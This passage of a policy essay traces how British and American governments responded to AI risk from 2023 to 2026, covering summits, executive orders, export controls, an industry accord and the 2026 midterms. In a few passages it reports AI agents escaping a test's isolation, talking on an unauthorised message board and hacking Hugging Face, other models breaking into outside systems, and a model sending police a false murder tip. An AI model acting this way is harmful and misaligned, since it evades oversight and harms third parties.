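The data also cover only 40 months, so they include no full four-year term. Some governments call early elections during a crisis, which could reduce attention to AI for reasons unrelated to the electoral calendar.

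A cruder check for the United States would be to compare the number of witnesses in the first and second years of each Congress. The two Congresses that have begun since ChatGPT's release provide two comparisons, and the Congress elected in November 2026 will add a third by the end of 2028.

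## AI risk in the British government, 2023 to 2026

Three prime ministers have governed Britain since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and only Keir Starmer took office by winning a general election. His party had promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful AI models, but by early December 2026 Parliament had passed no such law. What prime ministers said about AI changed most sharply under Rishi Sunak in 2023 and Andy Burnham in 2026, who both took office between elections.

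### Seven months under Sunak

On 29 March 2023 Sunak's government published a white paper setting out its policy on regulating AI. Ministers asked existing regulators to apply five general principles, proposed no immediate legislation and mentioned existential risk only in passing.

| Date in 2023 | Days since the white paper | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | 26 | The government promises £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models |
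| 24 May | 56 | Sunak meets the heads of three AI laboratories |
| 7 June | 70 | Sunak announces an international summit on AI safety |
| 26 October | 211 | Sunak announces an AI Safety Institute |
| 1 November | 217 | The summit opens at Bletchley Park |

The government's stated position first changed on 24 May, when Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and their joint statement listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. These three are the best-documented people to have briefed him before the shift. Others were influential by the summer. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had called in April for a slower race towards "God-like" AI, took charge of the taskforce in June. Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, helped to organise the summit, and Henry de Zoete advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street.

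It is less clear what changed Sunak's mind. In an October speech he quoted a warning about extinction that hundreds of AI experts had signed, but they published it on 30 May, six days after his meeting with the laboratory heads. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, describes a world that "woke up" to AI in early 2023, after ChatGPT, a stronger OpenAI model and an open letter calling for a pause. The model and the letter came out in the two weeks before the white paper, probably too late to alter it much. The white paper may therefore have been out of date when it was published, which would make Sunak's shift look more sudden than it was. He also had an ambition for Britain, telling a technology conference in June that he wanted the country to be the geographical home of global AI safety regulation.

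Sunak could move quickly because none of these steps needed a new law. Ministers had intended the taskforce's £100 million mainly to help Britain build and use its own large models. By the autumn the taskforce was testing models for dangerous abilities, and it became the AI Safety Institute. At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release.

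None of this was binding. Sunak said in October 2023 that he would not rush to regulate a technology that nobody fully understood. In February 2024 his ministers accepted that every country would eventually need to legislate, but they set no date.

### From Bletchley to Paris

The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, kept the emphasis on danger. Sixteen companies promised to publish how they would assess severe risks and when they would hold a model back. Sunak called a general election on the summit's last day.

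By the Paris meeting in February 2025, the main subject of the AI summits had become economic opportunity. The meeting produced investment pledges worth more than €100 billion, and the United States and Britain both refused to sign the closing statement. British officials said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security, which, taken at face value, means they found it too weak. But Britain had signed the statements at Bletchley and Seoul, and in Paris it took the same position as a new American administration whose vice president had just criticised the summit's guests for worrying about safety.

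Kraus finds that concern about AI risk also declined elsewhere. In 2023 the G7, a group of large democracies, adopted a code of conduct for AI developers that heavily emphasized reducing risk. In 2025 its leaders issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety". Kraus considers the Trump administration the main cause but not the only one, because France had turned against strict European rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, partly to protect its own start-up, Mistral. The change of government in Washington therefore sped up a shift that had already begun.

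Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, although in 2023 it had promised to study bias and misinformation. Ministers kept chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control on its agenda. The change is often presented as a retreat from safety, and it was one for the subjects that were dropped, but the new name is poor evidence that ministers had stopped worrying about catastrophe. It may even have protected the remaining work, because the American government was less likely to dislike it than the old name.

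### The bill that Labour promised

Labour's manifesto for the election of 4 July 2024 promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Thirteen days after the vote, the new government set out its programme in the King's Speech. It said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and its list of planned bills did not include one on AI. In November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said a law would come the following year.

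At that point it was reasonable to expect an AI bill. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, called Britain an exception to the setbacks elsewhere, because Labour seemed to be upholding most of the Conservatives' commitments on safety. In January 2025, however, the government published a plan for using AI to raise growth. In February, the press reported that ministers were delaying the bill to stay in step with the Trump administration. By June, ministers had put it off for at least another year to write a broader one that also covered copyright. Starmer left office without introducing either version.

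Critics have blamed growth, Washington and copyright, and each explanation has some support. The government was counting on AI to revive the economy and had little wish to burden its developers. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, points out that Britain also depends on American models. She cites research that found companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. Those figures only partly support her worry, because Britain was already missing some releases without a frontier AI law.

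Copyright also delayed AI legislation. Musicians, writers and film-makers objected to letting developers train models on their work without permission. Their dispute dominated the final stages of a separate data bill, which the two Houses of Parliament repeatedly sent back to each other. A broad AI bill would have reopened the dispute, and combining frontier safety with copyright gave opponents of either measure a reason to delay both.

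Kanishka Narayan, Burnham's AI minister, later used copyright to argue against legislating at all. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), he claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power supply and data centres to build such a system and its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese also quotes John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, who said the minister was overstating the law. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material in Britain risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, but it can buy licences and train lawfully.

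The bigger weakness is that copyright law on training in Britain does nothing about a dangerous model trained abroad and sold to British customers. The picture agency Getty sued Stability AI in London over an image generator but had to drop its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

### Burnham's first four months

Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026. AI had seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him at the time, according to the Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that Burnham has said others had to persuade him to have a cabinet minister for AI.

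Pressure for a law grew in September, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked real companies. A government update on AI that month listed no bill on frontier models. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* also describes a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel to prohibit artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of seriously damaging Britain's security. Sobel's bill had no government support, and bills from individual MPs rarely become law. Ministers also rejected a "kill switch" for shutting models down in an emergency.

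At the Labour conference that autumn, Burnham promised to put AI "centre stage" when Britain led the G20 group of large economies in 2027. His tone became much more urgent at the end of November:

- In the week before the 30th, a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI.
- On the 28th he telephoned Amodei and Hassabis, two of the three men Sunak had met in May 2023.
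- On the 29th the AI Security Institute's directors wrote to him. One of them was de Zoete, Sunak's former adviser.
- On the 30th he told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point".

de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human involvement. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that its abilities could outrun people's capacity to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes their view that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

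Tom Ough, a writer quoted in The Week, thinks it took the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised". The conference speech shows that Burnham was already interested about two months earlier, so the attack and the letter better explain his urgency than the start of his concern. They came too close together to separate their effects. The letter had an advantage over the briefings by ControlAI and other campaigners because it came from the government's own experts, at an institute whose measurements he could use. The institute's researchers had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 they put the doubling time at under five months, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

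Burnham responded with a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a plan for an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the compact's four aims: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. He hopes G20 leaders will sign it in November 2027, although he admitted that the world could not wait that long to act. He did not promise a British law on frontier models. Four days later King Charles and several AI companies announced their own principles, which were not intended to prescribe a regulatory system, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

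### The nearest thing to a binding rule

The government sought one new legal power over AI. On 19 October it tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that it could learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that consultation and secondary legislation (the detailed rules ministers make under an act) would have to follow.

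Accounts of the amendment differ sharply. Smith thinks it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish them for refusing. If a power company used a model, she argues, the developer could count as one of its critical suppliers. Miller, in *Cyber security*, calls the measure too weak. He writes that it lets the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and leaves near misses to voluntary reporting. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. (Miller's company monitors AI agents, so he has an interest in stricter rules.)

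The narrower account fits the government's stated purpose better, though broad wording can allow uses that ministers do not mention. The bill had still not passed at the end of November. Even if it becomes law, collecting information after an accident is much less than the manifesto promised, which was to regulate the companies building the most powerful models.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten remaining gaps, including the lack of any legal right to examine a model before release or to halt an unsafe one. Seven of the committee's eleven MPs belong to the governing party. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the institute, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.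 It concedes that American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. Britain therefore has limited power over what those firms build, but Parliament could still set conditions for selling a model in the country.

### What the institute kept

The bill's disappearance, the growth plan and the refusal to sign the Paris summit declaration all suggest that ministers became less concerned about AI after the Bletchley summit, though some of the government's concern may have moved into the institute. Ministers had a large majority in Parliament, so they could not blame the opposition for blocking the bill, as an American president might.

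The institute's record, however, suggests that the government's concern lasted. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the institute's budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, which receives some $10 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But it made these promises after a summer of alarming incidents, so they are weak evidence that concern survived the quiet period before those incidents. 10 Downing Street says the previous Spending Review put £200 million into AI testing and cyber defence. That is better evidence, because ministers agreed to it in 2025, when they were talking mostly about growth.

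The institute also kept publishing through the changes of government and name. It released free software for testing models in 2024, measured the growth of their hacking skills, and supported an international scientific report on AI safety. Concern therefore seems to have lasted among officials while it faded among the politicians above them, and the officials were in a position to revive it in November 2026. Leicht had predicted something like this two years earlier, arguing that institutes were the main gain of the first policy window because their advice would be influential when the next one opened.

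An institute can also make a law seem less necessary. British ministers can point to theirs, as members of Congress in 1977 could point to the NIH guidelines as a reason not to finish their genetic engineering bills. But the institute can test a model only if the developer agrees, and it cannot delay a release when its findings differ from the company's. Burnham first responded to the institute's warning by asking the companies for more transparency and offering them the institute's help with testing.

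## AI risk in the White House, 2023 to 2026

American presidents acted on AI without waiting for Congress, mostly through executive orders, which are written instructions to federal agencies that the next president can cancel. Joe Biden used one in October 2023 to make AI developers report their safety tests, and Donald Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office in January 2025. In June 2026, Trump's Commerce Department imposed controls that took two of the most capable AI models offline. By the end of September, he was asking AI companies to regulate themselves.

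| Date | Step | What moved |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2023 | White House meets AI executives and obtains voluntary commitments | Attention and stated concern rose |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Binding action |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes it | Binding action, in reverse |
| February 2025 | Vice President Vance speaks in Paris | Stated concern fell |
| July 2025 | Trump publishes an AI action plan | Attention, mainly to growth |
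| 11 December 2025 | Trump orders agencies to oppose state AI laws | Binding on agencies, to reduce regulation |
| March 2026 | White House sends Congress a legislative framework | Attention |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Concern about hacking rose; binding on agencies only |
| 12 June 2026 | Commerce Department restricts two Anthropic models | Binding action on a developer, for 18 days |
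| Mid-September 2026 | Trump rejects guardrails | Attention, without stated concern |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign an accord | Attention; voluntary pledges |
| 4 October 2026 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | Attention |
| 3 December 2026 | White House announces dates for auditors and board reviews | Attention; the pledges gained deadlines |

### Biden's order

Biden had been president for 22 months when OpenAI released ChatGPT. On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House, and Biden joined them briefly. In July seven companies promised, among other things, to have outside experts help test their models before release. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, later told the Associated Press that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain, and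 that it had given him plenty more to worry about. Officials were already working on AI risk before Biden saw the film, just as Reagan's officials were already working on computer security before he saw *WarGames*.

Executive Order 14110 turned some of the July promises into legal requirements. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, counts only two main categories of regulation in the order, one for AI developers and one for cloud companies. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, theft protection and safety test results of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold above any model publicly known at the time. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. The order also called for cloud companies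 to report foreign customers who trained large models, but the department never finalized the rule it proposed.

The order did not give the government power to stop a model's release. A developer could report that its model had failed every test and still sell it. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* describes the Biden-era rules as requiring safety reviews, which makes them sound stricter than they were.

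In November 2023 the administration also announced an AI Safety Institute at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). OpenAI and Anthropic later agreed to give it access to major new models for testing before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include the other frontier developers.

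Biden signed his executive order on AI 11 months after ChatGPT's release and 33 months into his term. No election took place between the rise in concern about AI risk and the signing of this binding order.

### One signature on the first day

Trump had campaigned on a promise to repeal Biden's "dangerous" order, and he did so within hours of taking office, 448 days after Biden signed it. This is the fastest policy change after an election of the cases here, because a president can revoke an executive order with one signature and no votes. It also did not require anyone to change his mind, since the voters had replaced the president.

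In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that he was not there to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* uses the speech as an example of how sharply official interest can fall. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

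Most of the action plan of July 2025 concerned building data centres and removing obstacles to AI companies. But it also gave the renamed centre the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, and it recommended research into making AI systems easier to understand and control. The administration had dropped the word "safety" but kept some of the concerns behind it, as Britain had done that February.

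Trump next tried to curb state AI laws. Some Republicans in Congress had tried and failed to attach a moratorium on state AI regulation to must-pass bills. They wanted federal law to override state AI laws, which is called preemption. An executive order cannot do that, so on 11 December 2025 Trump instead told the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and other agencies to act against the state laws, according to *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025). One method was to make some federal broadband money conditional on states not enforcing laws that the administration considered onerous.

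In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to adopt a framework that, as Reason (2026) describes it, would have blocked state rules on AI development and stopped states from punishing developers for what other people unlawfully did with their models. The White House opposed any new federal regulator and preferred to rely on existing agencies and industry standards, according to Newstex's *What the White House AI content licensing plan means for creators*. Even so, Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* told frontier laboratories to expect more questions from the government about what their models could do, and those questions started within weeks.

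### From Mythos to an executive order

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in the main operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave it to a limited group of organisations so that they could repair their software first, and also warned officials in person. David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's AI adviser, later said that Anthropic's Dario Amodei "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Sacks did not mean this as praise, but it fairly describes how the news reached Washington.

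That spring, officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible order for testing models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made the tests mandatory. Some officials spoke publicly of an "FDA for AI". By late May the tests in the draft were voluntary, and the White House had invited technology executives to a signing ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks lobbied against the order overnight. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to the American lead over China.

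He signed a very similar order on 2 June, 56 days after the Mythos announcement. The main change was that the government's early access to a model shrank from 90 days to 30. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* calls this a compromise between the administration's national security officials and its opponents of regulation. The text, published in Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), sets out a procedure for agencies to build within 60 days:

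1. The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of hacking ability, which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get the model early, so that they can strengthen their defences.

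Under section 3(c), none of this authorises mandatory licensing or clearance before release. The tests cover only hacking, so a model that could escape its developer's control but had ordinary hacking skills would apparently fall outside the order. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a continuing shift from AI safety, meaning how a model itself behaves, to AI security, meaning protection against attacks.

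### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic shut off access for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. According to The Next Web (2026), a warning to the treasury secretary from the head of Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, prompted the controls.

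On 26 June, the department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a small group of American organisations. The same day, OpenAI announced that it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 partners at the government's request. Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer" (Gold, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

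Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. In a letter seen by Reuters, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity (*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). A week later, the administration cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

The June controls were the first binding restriction on an American developer's release of a frontier model. They came 66 days after the Mythos announcement and 508 days into Trump's term. Even people who wanted regulation worried about how suddenly the controls came. Brad Carson, who runs a political fund supporting AI safety, told CNN that the government could properly recall a dangerous model but that this approach was "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter called the approach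 a "shadow AI policy", because the White House was shaping the industry case by case while maintaining that AI should not be regulated.

### Does a release now need approval?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) says that a new Senate bill requiring approval for each advanced model would in effect formalise "the Trump administration's current approach". It makes the remark in passing and gives no evidence. If this is right, the United States already licenses frontier models without a law requiring it.

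Section 3(c) of the June order, however, disclaims any licensing requirement. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without citing an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (July 2026) reported that the White House was taking over the choice of who received new models early. A White House official denied to CNBC that the White House approved releases. According to the fullest account of that denial, in the Romanian outlet Income Magazine's *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele*, the official said that testing was voluntary and that companies decided when and how widely to release a model.

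Lutnick's words are hard to reconcile with the denial. When he lifted the controls, he posted that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. His letter also said that the models no longer needed an export licence, which means they had needed one for 18 days. The Center for American Progress goes further and argues that these controls made every later request a threat. OpenAI's agreement to limit GPT-5.6 was barely voluntary, because the company had just seen the government take a competitor's product off the market.

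The evidence is much weaker after July. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that the framework was still secret in mid-October and that the public still did not know which models it covered. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are not independent support for the idea of a hidden licensing system. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that companies wanting early access were also confused about the government's list of trusted partners.

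Official documents show that one company needed an export licence in June 2026, and the companies' statements show that another held back a model because the government asked. "De facto licensing" describes those few weeks well. The documents do not establish that a release needs approval in December 2026. Using the term for December assumes that the secret framework works in the same way, which is plausible but unproven. A developer would still be taking a large risk by releasing a model over the government's objections, because the Commerce Department could impose controls again.

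### Break-ins and a promise of self-policing

In mid-July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI found on 20 July that its AI agents had probably done it during a test of their hacking abilities, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems, and some of the targets never noticed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

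In April, Mythos had made officials fear that Chinese or criminal hackers would misuse a model. The July attack on Hugging Face raised a different concern, because nobody had told the agents to carry it out.

Trump did not sound more worried after the Anthropic researcher resigned and Amodei called for slower development. Axios reported his view in September in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). He also called warnings about AI a "hoax" and blamed "negative forces" for them, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

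Within about two weeks he nevertheless signed a safety accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight. Each company would:

- monitor its models during training and use, including for attempts to hack or enter systems in unintended ways;
- give an internal team the job of checking that the monitoring worked;
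- have an outside auditor or evaluator check it too;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of getting problems fixed.

The accord has no penalties, and companies do not have to publish the audits. The government does not appoint the auditors or prescribe how they should test. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the approach as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

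On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff and has 120 days to write a report on risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due around the start of February 2027.

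The Force's language has been tougher than the president's. On 10 October it told companies to report rogue agents to federal authorities at once or face the consequences, the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reported in *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*. Days earlier, Anthropic had revealed that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and that it had taken more than two months to tell them. TRT Haber describes the instruction as the start of mandatory accountability, but its report names no law that the Force would enforce. The instruction is therefore better evidence of concern than of binding action.

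Two days later Scott Kupor, the Force's vice chair, said officials were "not just going to sit around" until companies reported they had done their work. He wanted the government to be able to verify safety claims, but he rejected a broad slowdown because rival countries would carry on. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports both remarks.

Officials met the companies again on 3 December and announced deadlines. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Board committees and minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, though CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim" to hold the board meetings by then. A company that misses a deadline will be embarrassed, but the accord does not let the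 government fine it.

### What moved the White House in 2026?

Demonstrations of model capabilities best explain the events from April to June. The March framework opposed new regulators, but by May officials were discussing a system like the one for regulating medicines. Mythos came between the two, and the resulting order addressed the same ability that Mythos had displayed. The Hugging Face break-in cannot have caused these events, because it happened a month after the export controls.

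Another possible explanation for those controls is the government's quarrel with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic was suing. The government also treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI, giving Anthropic an order and OpenAI a request. But officials considered GPT-5.6 comparable to Mythos and restricted it within two weeks, even though OpenAI had recently signed a contract with the Defense Department. Hostility may explain the severity of Anthropic's treatment better than it explains the decision to intervene. The Center for American Progress, which distrusts the administration's motives, accepts that another government might have done much the same.

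The administration restricted models in June, when the harm was still hypothetical, but turned to self-policing in September, after real companies had been attacked. This order suggests that incidents did not drive binding action, though they did influence what the accord covered. Its promise to stop models from hacking in unintended ways addresses the July break-ins almost directly. The October reporting instruction came days after the Philadelphia case.

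Industry pressure worked in both directions. Amazon's warning preceded the export controls, while Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks held up the June order. In September, Amodei, Altman and Musk were all calling for a more careful pace, and a voluntary pact let Trump respond without accepting rules he had opposed for 20 months. The midterms were five weeks away and public anxiety about AI was growing, which gave him another reason to be seen acting. Electoral and industry pressure explains the accord's weakness and timing better than a change in Trump's beliefs does.

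The White House kept working on the accord after the election, which is some evidence that it wasn't just a campaign gesture. The evidence is limited because the administration still had a political incentive to continue. Democrats were about to take control of Congress with bills much stricter than the accord, and a scheme with auditors and deadlines gave the administration an alternative to offer.

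Some people in the administration did become more concerned. Lutnick had treated security as a pretext for regulation in 2025, and a year later he was restricting models on security grounds. Officials such as Kupor now talk about checking companies' claims. But they worry mainly about hackers, foreign rivals and badly behaved products, and Trump's own statements give almost no sign that he fears losing control of AI.

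### An order falls and an office stays

The reporting duties Biden imposed ended when Trump revoked his order, but the Congressional Research Service notes that several tasks in Trump's own order of June 2026, issued 498 days later, resemble tasks in Biden's. Trump's order is just as easy to revoke. Lutnick's export controls lasted less than three weeks, and all that publicly remains of them is a list of promises from one company.

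The testing institute still exists after both presidents' changes of direction, at least as an office, and now has its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported in November that it had no permanent head. The administration hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

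Two former officials told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has altered the findings of a centre that publishes nothing. Britain's institute kept publishing under its new name, so a later government could see what it had found. A future president who wanted to restore American testing would inherit staff and agreements with developers, which is more than Biden had at the start of 2023. However, the public and Congress may not have access to much of the recent work.

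## Congress and AI after the November 2026 midterms

A federal statute on AI would be harder to undo than Biden's or Trump's executive orders, but it would have to pass Congress. The election of 3 November 2026 changed who controls Congress. By 1 December, Lau and colleagues counted at least 259 Democrats and 173 Republicans in the next House, with three seats assigned to neither party, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new members take office in January 2027.

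### What voters said about AI

In an NBC exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, doubts that AI was a defining issue. It cites an October poll by the New York Times and Siena in which less than 1% of the electorate named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote. Gallup found that voters ranked the subject tenth out of eleven issues, ahead of only climate change. Hashim, who would welcome a strict law, also does not think AI decided how people voted outside some local races and ballot measures.

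These polls can all be right, because they asked different questions. A voter asked about each issue separately can call the cost of living, corruption and AI all major factors, but if she has to pick one, she will almost certainly pick something other than AI.

The exit poll is weaker evidence of fear about frontier models because it combined AI with data centres. Someone angry about an electricity bill gave the same answer as someone worried about rogue software. Cato's state figures are a little more specific. They show that 58% of voters in Ohio, 56% in Texas and 55% in Mississippi agreed that AI will hurt society. Voters who called AI and data centres a major factor were more likely to favour the Democrat. Concern about AI may have led them to vote that way, or Democratic voters may simply have been more willing to name it as a factor.

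Leicht warned in January 2026 that broader politics would obscure any message from the midterms about AI, and he was largely right. Members of Congress may still react if they believe voters sent one, although research on earlier mandates suggests that such reactions fade. Politicians also noticed the campaign spending on AI. Leading the Future, the AI industry's main political fund, lost the only competitive race it entered, in South Carolina, while funds supporting AI safety did well. Hashim expects members to fear the industry's spending less as a result.

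### What passed on data centres

On the morning after the election, Hashim wrote that over 30 ballot measures to restrict data centres had passed. Two weeks later, Crowell & Moring counted over 40. The later count may include results that came in after Hashim wrote, but the firm does not list the measures, so "more than 30" is the safer figure. According to Cato, 21 of the measures that passed were in Ohio, roughly half to two-thirds of the total.

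Some measures banned data centres from a city or county or paused construction, while others dealt with zoning or required developers to get approval. Voters took this binding action directly on election day, without going through a legislature. But the measures regulate buildings, and a company can train the same model in another county. They would affect frontier AI more if enough places adopted them to limit computing power. Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity, a forecast that also covers future state action.

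### Why there might be a window in 2027

Leicht's forecast of a short opening rests on the argument that the midterms removed Democrats' reason to wait. Before the election, they could expect better terms and more credit from the next Congress, and they could campaign against the technology industry in the meantime. Leicht also expected that as members set out their priorities for the new term, few could risk having nothing to say about AI.

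He was not confident that the resulting law would be good. Members who mainly want to have done something will bargain over whatever is popular, and he feared they would drop frontier safety measures that got in the way of a deal. He advised campaigners to build such measures into bills on popular subjects. A child-safety law, for example, could require testing the underlying models for deception and flattery.

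In his account, the presidential primaries end the opening for a compromise in Congress because they reward candidates who stand apart from their party. Vice President Vance would have to defend the administration's record on AI, and Senator Josh Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida were already preparing to attack it as AI sceptics. Among Democrats, left-wing populists could attack Gavin Newsom, California's governor, who cannot turn fully against AI without upsetting donors in his state. A compromise would take the issue away from all these challengers.

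The first part of the forecast has held up, since Congress passed no frontier AI law before the midterms. The closing date is less certain because Leicht assumed thin majorities, in which a few ambitious defectors could sink a bill, and House Democrats now have votes to spare. The 1962 drug law passed four weeks before an election because nobody wanted to defend opposing it, and candidates might treat AI the same way if opposition to regulation became embarrassing enough. The presidential campaign could also start early. In the first week of December 2026, the newsletter Transformer was already profiling possible candidates by their positions on AI.

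Claims that the window for AI policy is closing also deserve some suspicion, because they help sponsors recruit votes. In July 2026, Congressman Scott Peters said in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the window to get AI policy right "is closing." Five months later, people were describing another closing window.

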